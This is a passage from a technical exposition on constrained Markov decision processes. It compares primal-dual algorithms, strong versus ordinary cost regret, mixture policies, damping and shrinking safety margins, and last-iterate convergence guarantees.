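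The cap on the Lagrange multiplier must therefore be higher than the multiplier's optimal value. Both regrets grow no faster than the square root of $K$, up to constants, but the proof does not bound the cost of any single policy. Müller and colleagues stress that a better proof would not remove the cancellation, because the algorithm actually oscillates.

Ordinary and strong cost regret differ widely in the toy problem. With η = 0.01 and 10,000 episodes, the algorithm cycles about seven times and exceeds the budget in roughly half the episodes. Its ordinary cost regret never rises much above 200, because the Lagrange multiplier never rises much above 2, but its strong cost regret reaches about 1,400. With η = 0.001 and a million episodes, the ordinary regret stays below about 2,000, so the bound on its average falls from 0.02 to 0.002 per episode. The strong regret reaches about 140,000,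 so its average stays at 0.14 per episode. The last policy can have any $p$ from about 0.10 to 0.90, depending on when training stops.

### Swings in simulations

Lu and colleagues ran an equivalent of this toy problem in 2026, with a budget of 0.3 instead of 1/2, so the optimal policy acts fast 30 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 rounds, a standard primal-dual method with a policy step of about 1.39 and a dual step of about 0.06 kept oscillating. Their method, which adds damping terms to both updates, converged to the optimum with no violation. Since the problem has one state and noise-free rewards and costs, neither exploration nor estimation error can explain the difference.

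Müller and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern when the agent did have to learn. They ran the standard algorithm in the five-state simulation described above for 4,000 episodes at each of six step sizes from 0.05 to 0.2. A larger step made the policies oscillate faster, but no step size made the swings smaller, as the calculation with $D$ would suggest. Only the damping terms reduced them. The dual algorithm also failed to settle. The problem is easy to miss in the plot of strong regret, where the curve looks as if it might be levelling off over the 4,000 episodes. Only the plot of individual policies shows that the swings continue at the same size.

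Kitamura and colleagues used a larger random problem, with 30 states, three actions and ten steps per episode, in which each action's cost equalled its reward. Efroni and colleagues' primal-dual algorithm oscillated again. Kitamura and colleagues also removed one component at a time from their own algorithm. Without damping, it oscillated. With damping, it learned slowly when the exploration bonus was cruder, and settled on a slightly wrong policy when the step size and damping were fixed. This suggests that the lack of damping causes the swings. The published curves come from a single run, although Kitamura and colleagues saw similar behaviour with other random seeds.

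Ding and colleagues compared methods using a step size of 0.1, and the standard method's last policy violated the constraint. They also tested PID, a method from control engineering that updates the Lagrange multiplier using the current constraint violation and its trend as well as the accumulated total. PID removed nearly all the oscillation, but its reward was far below the optimum.

The swings depend on a conflict between reward and cost, which all of these problems have. If the slow action in the toy problem carried the cost instead, the agent would act fast more and more often, its cost would fall below the budget, and the Lagrange multiplier would stay at zero. Müller and colleagues had to build the conflict in, because rewards and costs drawn independently at random are nearly unrelated in a problem with many states and actions, which makes the constraint easy to meet.

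The test problems are therefore unusual among random CMDPs, but they may be typical of real ones. Müller and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that has to arrive quickly without speeding or driving on the pavement, where breaking the rules is the fastest option. They argue that there would be little reason to specify a constraint without such a conflict. Anyone testing a primal-dual algorithm should choose a problem in which the agent must give up reward to stay within the budget, since the algorithm can look stable on any other.

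## Can the average of all the policies be deployed instead?

A primal-dual algorithm can stop at almost any point in its cycle, so its last policy may be far over or under budget. Its policies do well on average, however, so theorists often return the mixture policy, which picks one of the $K$ stored policies uniformly at random for each episode.

### From regret to a policy

If the draw picks $\pi_k$, the expected cost of the episode is $V_c(\pi_k)$. Each policy has a chance of $1/K$, so the mixture's expected cost is

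$$V_c(\pi_{\text{mix}}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} V_c(\pi_k) = b + \frac{R_c(K)}{K}.$$

The second step only takes the budget out of each term. The same argument gives $V_r(\pi_{\text{mix}}) = V_r(\pi^*) - R_r(K)/K$ for the reward. If cost regret is at most $\sqrt{K}$, the mixture exceeds the budget by at most $1/\sqrt{K}$, so 10,000 episodes are enough for an epsilon of 0.01. Any sublinear bound on cost regret gives an epsilon-feasible mixture after enough episodes, and a sublinear bound on reward regret also makes it nearly optimal.

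The primal-dual algorithm cycles in the toy problem. With a step size of 0.01 and 10,000 episodes, the mixture of all the policies acts fast with probability at most about 0.52, no matter how far the last policy's probability of acting fast is from 1/2.

Liu, Li and Yang use this conversion to turn their regret bounds into a guarantee about the policy they return. Their algorithm runs a mixture in each training episode, so the final policy is a mixture of mixtures. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári also return a mixture in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022), but their agent learns from a simulator.

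Cancellation does no harm here, so even the alternating agent has an optimal mixture. Ordinary cost regret is therefore the right measure for anyone who will actually deploy the mixture.

The conversion covers only expected cost, averaged over the draw of the policy and the randomness in the episode. It also assumes the same environment and starting states as in training. The mixture must use one policy for the whole episode, because switching partway can produce behaviour that none of the $K$ costs includes. Regret bounds usually hold only with high probability over the training data, so there is still a small chance that training produced a bad set of policies.

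### One draw or many

Several recent papers on constrained learning advise against mixtures. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that relying on a mixture can be dangerous because the policy drawn from it may badly violate the constraints. Zhou, Wei and Ying (2023) point out in *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* that a mixture may be near-optimal over many episodes but far from optimal in each one.

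This objection needs some care, because every policy in a CMDP meets its budget only in expectation. If the user of the alternating agent's mixture draws a new policy for each episode, every episode costs 1 with probability one half and 0 otherwise, just as under the single optimal policy $p = 1/2$. Over 1,000 episodes, the average cost of either would almost certainly lie between 0.45 and 0.55.

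If the user draws once and keeps the result, the average cost is either 0 or 1 for as long as the policy is in use, though the expected cost over the draw is still 1/2. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, Wei, Li and Yang (2025) study a similar setting, where a single run never ends. They draw one deterministic policy at the start, which is then "followed forever". Even their strict guarantee, which allows no violation, applies to the average over possible draws, so in the toy problem it would permit a 50% chance of exceeding the budget permanently.

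Suppose a manufacturer sells the delivery robot to 1,000 hospitals, and each robot chooses once, at random, between the main hall and the service corridor, with a 1/4 chance of choosing the hall. The average across all the hospitals is 0.2 collisions per shift, exactly the budget. But about 250 hospitals have a robot that always uses the hall and causes 0.5 collisions per shift. The manufacturer can truthfully report that its robots meet the budget on average, even though the robots at those hospitals exceed it.

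A mixture is reasonable when one user runs many short episodes and can tolerate an occasional high-cost one, as with a monthly spending limit spread over thousands of small purchases. The user could also run the stored policies in rotation. Their costs then average out over each full cycle without depending on random draws, and the user knows in advance when each policy will run. Neither method suits a single long deployment or a task where one bad episode could do irreversible damage.

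### Storing the policies

Deploying a mixture also requires storing all its policies. If each policy is a neural network with a million parameters and takes up four megabytes, 10,000 policies take up 40 gigabytes. Wei and colleagues' formula requires more than 50 million iterations for a permitted error of 0.1 when costs and rewards per step lie between 0 and 1. Many of those iterations may produce the same policy, so a user could store each distinct policy once with a count, but the proof does not guarantee that there are few distinct policies.

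An alternative that needs less storage is to choose an episode number at random before training and save only the policy from that episode. The same formula for expected cost still holds, but the user is committed to a single draw and faces the same risk as the 250 hospitals.

In principle, mixing a few policies is enough. A mixture's expected reward and cost are weighted averages of those of its policies, so the achievable pairs of reward and cost fill a convex shape whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. With one budget, an optimal point lies on an edge, and mixing the two policies at the ends of that edge reproduces it. Wei and colleagues note that two policies are also enough for long-run averages. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) refines the count for several constraints and applies the result to sensors with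 limited resources. It shows that $r + 1$ deterministic policies are enough, where $r$ counts only the independent constraints that the optimum meets exactly.

Matching an arbitrary policy may take one more deterministic policy than matching an optimal one, because an arbitrary policy's point can lie inside the shape. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that $d + 1$ deterministic policies can match any policy on $d$ measures of performance, in a class of problems where every run eventually ends. With one reward and one cost, three deterministic policies are therefore enough.

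Someone still has to find the right two policies and their weights. A small linear program would do this if the cost and reward of each stored policy were known, and it could also choose weights that bring the mixture back within the budget. But no weights can do that for the agent that approached the budget from outside, because all its policies are over budget. Leaving out the first 5,000 policies lowers the mixture's probability of acting fast only from 0.51 to about 0.506. Such an agent needs a safety margin during learning. Vaswani and colleagues also use one when they want a mixture with no violation.

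### Turning the mixture into one policy

A single policy can have exactly the same expected reward and cost as a mixture. Let $q_h^k(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi_k$ is in state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$ there. These *visit frequencies*, also called occupancy measures, determine the expected cost, which is the sum over all steps, states and actions of the visit frequency times the cost of the action. The mixture's visit frequencies are the averages

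$$\bar q_h(s,a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_h^k(s,a).$$

The single policy takes each action as often as the mixture does among its visits to that state:

$$\bar\pi_h(a\mid s) = \frac{\bar q_h(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \bar q_h(s,a')} .$$

In a state that the mixture never visits, any action will do.

This works because all policies have the same distribution of states at the first step. The formula gives the new policy the mixture's action probabilities in each state, so both take each action there with the same frequency. They therefore have the same distribution of states at the second step, and the same reasoning applies to each later step. Because the new policy takes each action in each state as often as the mixture does, it has the same expected reward and expected cost, including any small excess over the budget.

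The denominator matters because policies visit different states. Suppose an agent moves left or right twice and incurs a cost of 1 only if it moves right both times. Policy A goes right at first and always left afterwards. Policy B goes left at first and always right afterwards. Neither ever incurs a cost, so their mixture doesn't either. The table compares two ways of combining them into one policy.

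| Chance of moving right | Policy A | Policy B | Average of action probabilities | Weighted by visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After moving right | 0 | 1, but never gets there | 1/2 | 0 |
| After moving left | 0, but never gets there | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Expected cost | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

Averaging the action probabilities gives what B would do after moving right the same weight as what the other policy would do, although B never moves right on the first step. The resulting policy goes right twice in a quarter of episodes. With a budget of 0.1, two feasible policies would have an infeasible average.

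The error can also go the other way. If one policy always moves right and the other always moves left, their mixture has a cost of 1/2, but the average of their action probabilities again has a cost of 1/4. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) gives the general reason, which is that the expected total is neither convex nor concave in the action probabilities. Even if a mixture's weights converge to optimal ones, the averaged action probabilities need not converge to an optimal policy. Averaging the probabilities is harmless if the policies differ only in one state at one step, because they then reach that state equally often at that step.

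Papers usually write the mixture as $\bar\pi = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \pi_k$, and a programmer who takes this notation literally will mistakenly average the action probabilities. The regret bound does not apply to the resulting policy, or to one made by averaging the parameters of neural networks.

### What the single policy needs

Averaging visit frequencies leaves only one policy to store, but computing the frequencies requires the environment's transition probabilities. Chen, Dong and Wang (2021), in *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, list this as one of two main difficulties with methods that solve for visit frequencies by linear programming. The other is the size of the frequency table, which has an entry for every state and action.

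A learner can use estimated transition probabilities, but their errors accumulate. Suppose an episode has 20 steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the estimated probability that an action leads to any given set of next states can be off by up to 0.001. The state distribution can then be off by 0.001 at the second step, 0.002 at the third and 0.019 at the last. The estimated total cost can be off by the sum of these errors over all 20 steps, 0.19.

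*Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) deals with this by lowering the budget. Its agents take turns improving their policies while the others keep theirs fixed, so each agent needs a single policy instead of a mixture. The algorithm estimates a model from a simulator, averages visit frequencies in that model and derives one policy from the average. If the margin below the budget exceeds the combined estimation and optimisation errors, the policy is also feasible in the real environment.

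One can also count visits instead of modelling them. The training record already contains one episode from each policy, so the fraction of visits to a state on which the agent took a given action directly estimates the probability in the formula. The estimate is poor for rarely visited states. If the agent reached a state twice in 10,000 episodes, the estimated probability of each action there can only be 0, 1/2 or 1.

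Zhou and colleagues reduce the mixture to a few policies before counting visits. Their algorithm removes actions one at a time and checks whether this worsens the reward or the constraints. With a single constraint, at most one state at one step should still need two actions, which leaves at most two deterministic policies. The algorithm then learns how to weight these policies, runs the weighted mixture and computes a single policy from the visit counts. On a grid world with a budget of 0.5, that policy had a cost of 0.499. On a random problem, it earned a reward of 1.561, compared with an optimum of 1.573, and satisfied the constraint by a margin of 0.016.

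These results are encouraging for small problems, but they took millions of episodes. In the grid world, the counting phase alone lasted five million episodes, during which the agent still ran the mixture's individual policies. The proof also assumes that losing any necessary action causes a loss of at least some fixed size, so that the algorithm can detect it.

The single policy matches the mixture's averages, but its individual episodes can be very different. Suppose each episode consists of 20 decisions, each either fast, with a cost of 1, or slow, with no cost, and the budget is 10. A mixture that picks "always fast" or "always slow" with equal probability has a cost of 20 in half its episodes and 0 in the other half. If the state records only the step number, the single policy chooses between fast and slow independently at each step, and its cost reaches 15 or more in only about 2 per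 cent of episodes.

Variation between episodes can also increase. In an example from *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022), a policy repeats one action a fixed number of times and then stops. Suppose it always stops at the tenth step. A policy that ignores the step number but has the same total visit frequencies must stop with probability 1/10 at every step. Its episodes last ten steps on average, but one in ten ends at the first step and about one in eight lasts more than 20. Anyone who cares about single episodes must therefore look at the spread of costs as well as the average.

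### Doing without randomness

McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, prefers deterministic policies, which make no random choices, because people can predict them. Ruling out random choices lowers the reward, and in the toy problem the best feasible deterministic policy earns none.

With one budget on expected cost and a known model, a planner can easily find a feasible deterministic policy if there is one. It can ignore the reward, work backwards to the policy with the lowest expected cost, and compare that cost with the budget. Finding the feasible deterministic policy with the highest reward is still NP-hard. Finding even one feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard, as mentioned earlier, only when there are two or more budgets.

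McMahan proves that when there is one budget, a planner can nevertheless get close to the best deterministic policy in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required. His algorithm minimises cost while requiring a certain amount of reward. At each step it tracks how much reward the policy must still earn and divides this requirement among the possible next states. It rounds the required rewards to keep the number of cases manageable, but it never rounds the costs, so the approximation gives up a little reward without pushing the policy over the budget.

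A randomised policy has no advantage over a deterministic one when the total cost must stay within the budget at every moment of every possible run. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that for every randomised policy that meets such a constraint, some deterministic policy also meets it and earns at least as much reward. All the random choices can be made before the run starts, and each possible set of choices then gives a deterministic policy that meets the constraint. The randomised policy's expected reward is the average over these deterministic policies, so at least one of them must earn that much or more. That policy may have to remember past costs, and finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with one state and two actions. The argument fails when only the expected cost must stay within the budget, because some of the deterministic policies may then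 exceed the budget while others stay below it.

Randomness also does not help with the constraint described earlier, which must hold at every step. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* explains that randomness only moves the violation to the next step. A mixture of stored policies therefore meets this constraint only if every policy in it does, so one unsafe policy among 10,000 makes the mixture infeasible.

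## What is gained when safe episodes cannot offset unsafe ones?

A user who draws one policy from a mixture and keeps it needs to know how many of the stored policies are unsafe. A bound on strong cost regret, which adds up only the excesses over the budget, limits that number. Efroni and colleagues proved that strong cost regret stays below a multiple of $\sqrt{K}$ for their linear-programming algorithms, but they could bound only ordinary cost regret for their dual and primal-dual algorithms. In 2020 they left open whether such methods could also achieve a bound on strong cost regret.

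The question matters because the linear programs grow quickly. With 1,000 states, ten actions and 20 steps, the larger of the two programs has roughly 200 million unknowns, and the agent must solve a new one in every episode. The smaller program has about 200,000, but its regret bound has a much larger constant term. Primal-dual algorithms need far less computation. Müller and colleagues mention two early answers that lack this advantage: a computationally inefficient dual method from 2023 and a primal-dual method from 2024 with exponential running time.

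### How many episodes can be unsafe?

Let $R$ be the strong cost regret after $K$ episodes, and let $N_\varepsilon$ be the number of episodes that exceeded the budget by $\varepsilon$ or more. Each of these episodes adds at least $\varepsilon$ to $R$, and no episode subtracts anything. Therefore $\varepsilon N_\varepsilon \le R$, or

$$N_\varepsilon \le \frac{R}{\varepsilon}.$$

The agent with rare lapses reaches this limit exactly, with 100 lapses of size 1/2 and a strong cost regret of 50.

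The same bound means that a policy drawn at random from training exceeds the budget by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $R/(K\varepsilon)$. Suppose the delivery robot's strong cost regret averages 0.001 collisions per shift, and the manufacturer draws one stored policy for each of 1,000 hospitals. On average, at most ten hospitals will get a robot that exceeds the budget by 0.1 collisions per shift or more. Ordinary cost regret gives no such bound, which is why 250 hospitals in the earlier example could get a robot that always used the main hall.

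The bound does not limit how many policies exceed the budget by the average, $R/K$, or less. If $R$ is 100 after 10,000 episodes, at most 1,000 policies exceed the budget by 0.1, but all 10,000 could exceed it by 0.01. Müller and colleagues point out that a learner can avoid this problem by lowering its budget by a safety margin. An episode that breaks the true budget then exceeds the lowered one by at least the margin, so the counting bound applies. If strong cost regret against the lowered budget is $\sqrt{K}$, a margin of $K^{-1/4}$ leaves at most $K^{3/4}$ episodes over the true budget. For a million episodes, this gives a margin of 0.03 and at most 32,000 unsafe episodes, or about 3 per cent.

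Low strong cost regret also makes the reward figures more trustworthy. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* shows that a policy can earn more than the optimal one only by exceeding the budget, and then by at most $\lambda^*$ times the excess, where $\lambda^*$ is the right price on cost. The same is true in a CMDP, because no policy has a higher score than the optimal one at that price. The hospital's main hall reaches this limit too: it exceeds the budget by 0.3 collisions, the price is 10, and it earns 3 points more than the optimal policy. Unsafe episodes can therefore hide only a limited amount of poor performance elsewhere:

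$$R_r^{+}(K) \le R_r(K) + \lambda^* R_c^{+}(K),$$

where $R_r^{+}$ is the strong reward regret, which counts only the episodes that earn less than the optimal policy.

### Damping the swings

Müller and colleagues gave the first positive answer for an efficient primal-dual algorithm in 2024. They add two damping terms to the Lagrangian:

$$L_\tau(\pi,\lambda) = L(\pi,\lambda) + \tau\Big(\mathcal{H}(\pi) + \tfrac12\lambda^2\Big).$$

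$\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, which is higher when its choices are more random, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the damping. The entropy term pulls the policy away from extremes. The other term shrinks the price slightly at every update, because the price is updated to reduce $L_\tau$.

With suitable step sizes, the policy and the multiplier $\lambda$ now spiral inwards instead of cycling, but they settle slightly away from the correct solution. In the toy problem, the damped solution satisfies $p = 1/2 + \tau\lambda$, so it is always over the budget of $1/2$. With $\tau = 0.01$, the agent settles at about 0.51. For a run of 4,000 episodes, the theoretical value of $\tau$ is 0.31, and the agent would settle at 0.72.

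Strong damping therefore settles quickly but leaves a large error, while weak damping settles slowly. Müller and colleagues balance the two by setting $\tau$ to $K^{-1/7}$ and making the step size proportional to $K^{-5/7}$. They also let $\lambda_{\max}$, the cap on the multiplier, grow like $K^{1/14}$, which they need to bound each constraint separately when there are several. Their bound on the excess in one episode contains the terms $\tau\lambda_{\max}$ and $1/\lambda_{\max}$, which both shrink only like $K^{-1/14}$. Over $K$ episodes these add up to $K^{13/14}$, or about $K^{0.93}$.

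Kitamura and colleagues improved this to $K^{6/7}$ by reducing the damping and the step size during training, in proportion to $k^{-1/7}$ and $k^{-11/14}$ respectively in episode $k$. They also changed the exploration bonus, the allowance for uncertainty that makes many algorithms keep retrying neglected actions. Their bonus depends on how often the agent has tried an action, so it does not grow while the action goes untried. None of these settings depends on $K$, so training can continue indefinitely.

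Kitamura and colleagues' Uniform-PAC guarantee limits the number of episodes that exceed the budget by more than $\varepsilon$ to a multiple of $\varepsilon^{-7}$. This implies that the $n$-th largest excess is at most of order $n^{-1/7}$, so the excesses over $K$ episodes add up to a regret of at most order $K^{6/7}$. They do not know whether the gap between this bound and $\sqrt{K}$ comes from their proof or from the method.

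### Charging for excess without credit for caution

*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025) closed that gap by setting the price differently, without damping or gradual updates. After each episode, its algorithm makes an optimistic estimate of the cost of the policy it has just used. If the estimate is within the budget, the algorithm sets the price to zero. Otherwise it sets the price to its maximum, which is high enough that no policy gains by exceeding the budget. This maximum is the number of steps in an episode plus one, divided by the Slater gap.

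The standard algorithm effectively gives the agent credit for unspent budget, while this one only charges for excess. Suppose the costs are known exactly. The policy updates come from an algorithm designed for rewards that may change arbitrarily between episodes, so the agent's total score falls short of the optimal policy's by at most some $E_K$ of order $\sqrt{K}$. The optimal policy is feasible, so no price can push its score below its reward. It follows that

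$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(V_r(\pi^*) - V_r(\pi_k) + \lambda_{\max}\max\{0,\,V_c(\pi_k)-b\}\Big) \le E_K .$$

An unsafe policy earns at most $\lambda^*$ times its excess more than the optimal one. Each term is therefore at least $\lambda_{\max} - \lambda^*$ times the excess, which is never negative, so no episode can offset another:

$$R_c^{+}(K) \le \frac{E_K}{\lambda_{\max}-\lambda^*}.$$

The standard algorithm has a bound of the same form, but only for ordinary cost regret. When the agent has to estimate the costs and transitions, the errors add further terms of order $\sqrt{K}$.

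In the toy problem, the maximum price is 4. With this pricing rule, the simple policy update from before and a step size of 0.01, the agent's odds of acting fast rise by about 1 per cent after an episode within the budget and fall by about 3 per cent after one over it. The policy repeats a cycle of four episodes, one of which exceeds the budget by 0.0025. After 10,000 episodes, the strong cost regret is about 6, compared with about 1,400 for the standard algorithm with the same step size. The policy still swings, but with this rule a smaller step size makes the swings smaller.

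The designers must know the Slater gap in advance to set the maximum penalty weight. The algorithm in *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (2025) has square-root bounds on reward regret and strong cost regret without assuming any Slater gap, even if rewards and costs change arbitrarily between episodes. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) also prevents a cautious episode from offsetting an earlier violation, because its penalty weight accumulates only positive estimated excesses.

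### A margin that shrinks slowly enough

Zuo and colleagues went further in 2026 with FlexDOME, a primal-dual algorithm whose strong cost regret grows at most logarithmically with the number of episodes $K$. In exchange, its strong reward regret grows like $K^{5/6}$. FlexDOME does not need to start from a known safe policy.

FlexDOME uses damping and also lowers the budget in episode $k$ by a margin $m_k$, which shrinks roughly like $k^{-1/6}$. If $e_k$ is the most that learning errors can add to the policy's cost, the excess over the true budget is at most

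$$\max\{0,\; e_k - m_k\}.$$

Four things contribute to $e_k$. The effect of the starting policy fades like $k^{-1/2}$, and the error from finite update sizes fades like $k^{-1/3}$. The error from limited data and the bias from damping fade more slowly, roughly like $k^{-1/6}$. Zuo and colleagues make the margin shrink no faster than the slowest of these errors, with a multiplier large enough to cover all four. After some episode the margin is always larger than the error, so only the episodes up to that point add to strong cost regret.

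How fast the error and the margin shrink matters more than their starting sizes. Suppose the error is $0.2/\sqrt{k}$ and the margin is $0.1/\sqrt[3]{k}$ in episode $k$. The error is larger at first, but the margin catches up at episode 64, and strong cost regret stops growing at about 0.6. If the two formulas are swapped, the agent is safe for the first 64 episodes but may be unsafe in every episode after that. Its strong cost regret can then reach about 30 after 10,000 episodes and keep growing.

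Earlier analyses with safety margins only required the margins to cover the total error, which is enough for ordinary cost regret. Suppose the toy agent aims for a cost of 0.49 per episode instead of the limit of 0.5, and hits this target for 9,800 episodes. It is then 98 units under the limit in total, so it could act fast in each of the next 196 episodes without ordinary cost regret rising above zero. Strong cost regret would be 98, because the safe episodes would not offset the unsafe ones. Damping matters for the same reason, because an oscillating policy can repeatedly overshoot a small margin.

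The margin also explains the reward regret. Aiming below the budget reduces the reward in each episode in proportion to the margin, and margins of $k^{-1/6}$ add up to order $K^{5/6}$ over $K$ episodes. Zuo and colleagues say that changing the rates alone would not reduce this to $\sqrt{K}$.

The constant in the violation bound can be enormous. The proof allows for the largest possible violation in every episode until the margin has shrunk to half the Slater gap. For the problem in the paper's experiments, with 20 states, five actions and five steps, the formula gives roughly $10^{27}$ episodes before this happens, even with the largest possible Slater gap.

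In the experiments, Zuo and colleagues therefore multiplied the margin by $10^{-5}$ and the exploration bonus by $10^{-3}$. With the largest possible gap, the scaled margin would fall from about 0.26 in the first episode to 0.05 in the last. Each action's cost equalled its reward, as in the toy problem. They ran each algorithm for 80,000 episodes with five random seeds. When the agent saw only noisy samples of the budget, FlexDOME's violations stayed close to zero, while the standard primal-dual algorithm and Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm oscillated and kept accumulating violations. With a known, fixed budget, FlexDOME was again safer but had slightly higher reward regret than Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm. Removing the damping brought back severe oscillations.

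These results support the combination of damping and a shrinking margin, but do not test the margin in the theorem. Zuo and colleagues also compared several scales for the margin and found that larger ones reduced violations but increased reward regret. Someone training a real machine may not be able to make this comparison, because the trial runs could break the constraint.

### From exponents to episodes

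A small difference in the exponent can make a large difference in the average violation. If strong cost regret over $K$ episodes is exactly $K^{\alpha}$, the average violation per episode is $K^{\alpha-1}$, which falls very slowly when $\alpha$ is close to 1. The table sets all constants to 1 and omits logarithmic factors.

| Strong cost regret | Proved by | Episodes until the average violation is 0.1 | Until it is 0.01 |
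|---|---|---|---|
| $K^{0.93}$ | Müller and colleagues | $2 \times 10^{14}$ | $4 \times 10^{28}$ |
| $K^{6/7}$ | Kitamura and colleagues | 10 million | $10^{14}$ |
| $\sqrt{K}$ | Efroni and colleagues (linear programming), Stradi and colleagues | 100 | 10,000 |
| constant | Zuo and colleagues | 10 | 100 |

At one episode per second, 100 episodes take less than two minutes, 10 million take almost four months, and $2 \times 10^{14}$ take about six million years. FlexDOME's row is less impressive given its reward regret, since its average loss of reward falls to 0.1 only after a million episodes.

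Real constants are much larger than 1. Stradi and colleagues' bound includes the cube of the number of steps, the number of states (counting each state once per step), and the square root of the number of actions. For a problem with five states, five actions and five steps, the product of these factors is about 7,000. The bound on the average violation then takes about five billion episodes to reach 0.1, instead of the 100 it would take with a constant of 1.

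These are all upper bounds, so comparing them may not show which algorithm is faster in practice. After 4,000 episodes, the $K^{0.93}$ formula still allows an average violation of 0.56. In simulations of that length, Müller and colleagues' damped algorithm did better than the theory suggested, but they had chosen the step size and damping by trial and error. With the values from the theorem, the damping would have taken many more episodes to show a benefit.

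### Where the unsafe episodes fall

A bound on strong cost regret limits the total excess but not when it occurs. If the total is at most 100 after 10,000 episodes, the toy agent can act fast in at most 200 of them, but these could be the last 200.

The bound also does not guarantee that any policy is exactly feasible, as in the example of the agent that approached the budget from outside. Even a constant bound allows the policy in every episode $k$ to exceed the budget by $1/(4k^2)$, because these excesses add up to less than 0.42 however long training lasts.

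## When does the final policy itself become safe?

A bound on strong cost regret does not limit when the unsafe episodes happen, so someone who installs the last policy needs a guarantee about that policy. The usual one is *last-iterate convergence*. Müller and colleagues define it by two conditions on the policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ that a method produces:

$$V_r(\pi^*) - V_r(\pi_k) \to 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \max\{0,\; V_c(\pi_k) - b\} \to 0 .$$

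The policy may keep changing, as long as its reward approaches the optimum and any cost above the budget approaches zero. A method that converges in this sense also has sublinear strong regret, because when the errors approach zero, so does their average. Sublinear strong regret does not guarantee this convergence, as the agent with rare lapses shows.

A policy can converge to the optimal one very slowly. Suppose the toy agent, whose optimal policy acts fast with probability $p = 1/2$, uses $p = 1/2 + 1/(2\ln k)$ in episode $k$, from episode 3 onwards. This policy converges, but its excess is still 0.036 after a million episodes and takes about $5 \times 10^{21}$ episodes to fall below 0.01.

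### Counting mistakes and bounding them

A PAC guarantee limits the number of episodes with an error above one chosen accuracy ε, and uniform PAC does so for every ε at once. Either guarantee may fail with a small probability δ.

Dann and colleagues prove, for problems without constraints, that neither low regret nor a PAC guarantee implies convergence. A uniform PAC guarantee implies low regret, an ordinary PAC guarantee and convergence, with probability at least 1 − δ.

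Uniform PAC also gives a better regret bound than PAC at one accuracy. Suppose the worst possible error is 1, and at most $1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes have an error above ε. If this limit on the number of episodes holds only for ε = 0.01, then 10,000 of the first million episodes can have an error of 1 and the rest an error of 0.01, for a total regret of 19,900. If it holds for every ε, the total is at most about 2,000.

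More training does not remove the failure probability, because a learner that eventually stops trying an action may have given up on the better one, as in the slot machine example. Kitamura and colleagues set this probability, δ, to 0.1 in their experiments, which allows one run in ten to fail permanently.

Even uniform PAC does not limit when mistakes happen. With a bound of $1/\varepsilon^2$, the toy agent may act fast in about four episodes, and one of them could be the final episode. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives clinical trials as an example of why this matters, because later patients should receive better treatments than earlier ones. It proposes a *uniform last-iterate* guarantee, which bounds the error in every episode $t$ by a function such as $t^{-\kappa}$, up to logarithmic factors. If $\kappa$ is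 1/2, the bound after a million episodes is about 0.001. A decaying bound like this implies uniform PAC, with the number of episodes whose error exceeds $\varepsilon$ being of order $\varepsilon^{-1/\kappa}$.

| Guarantee | A toy agent that it still allows |
|---|---|
| Sublinear strong regret | acts fast whenever the episode number is a perfect square |
| PAC at an accuracy of 0.02 | always uses $p = 0.51$ |
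| Convergence | uses $p = 1/2 + 1/(2\ln k)$ |
| Uniform PAC | acts fast in episode 1,000,000 after a long safe run |
| Uniform last-iterate, with a bound of $1/\sqrt{t}$ | uses $p = 1/2 + 1/(2\sqrt{k})$ |

Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a rate faster than $t^{-1/2}$ in every problem. Algorithms that permanently drop an action once the data show it is worse come close to this rate. Optimistic algorithms, which assume each action is as good as the data plausibly allow, cannot come close to it, although some of them have nearly the best possible uniform PAC bound.

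These results also concern only reward. With a budget, a learner cannot drop the costly action, because the optimal policy in the toy problem takes it half the time. The learner would have to eliminate whole policies instead, as Liu and colleagues do for unconstrained problems with many states.

### A game with a single solution

The main way to make a primal-dual algorithm converge is to add the two damping terms described earlier, the policy's entropy and half the square of the price λ, each multiplied by τ. They work by breaking ties. At the right price in the toy problem, every policy had the same score, so nothing drew the agent towards $p = 1/2$. With the entropy term, each price has a single best policy:

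$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1-\lambda)/\tau}} .$$

With τ = 0.1, a multiplier λ of 1 gives $p = 0.5$, 0.9 gives 0.73, and 1.1 gives 0.27. For a policy that exceeds the budget, the quadratic term likewise gives a single best multiplier, $(p - 1/2)/\tau$. The only pair that satisfies both formulas is $p = 0.596$ and λ = 0.961.

In larger problems, the expected reward is not concave in the action probabilities, so the usual theory of such games does not apply directly. Müller and colleagues work with visit frequencies instead. The entropy term makes the objective strictly concave in these frequencies, and the quadratic term makes it strongly convex in the price, so the damped game has one solution.

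### Why the swings die out

Write $p_\tau$ and $\lambda_\tau$ for the damped solution. The proofs measure how far the agent is from it by

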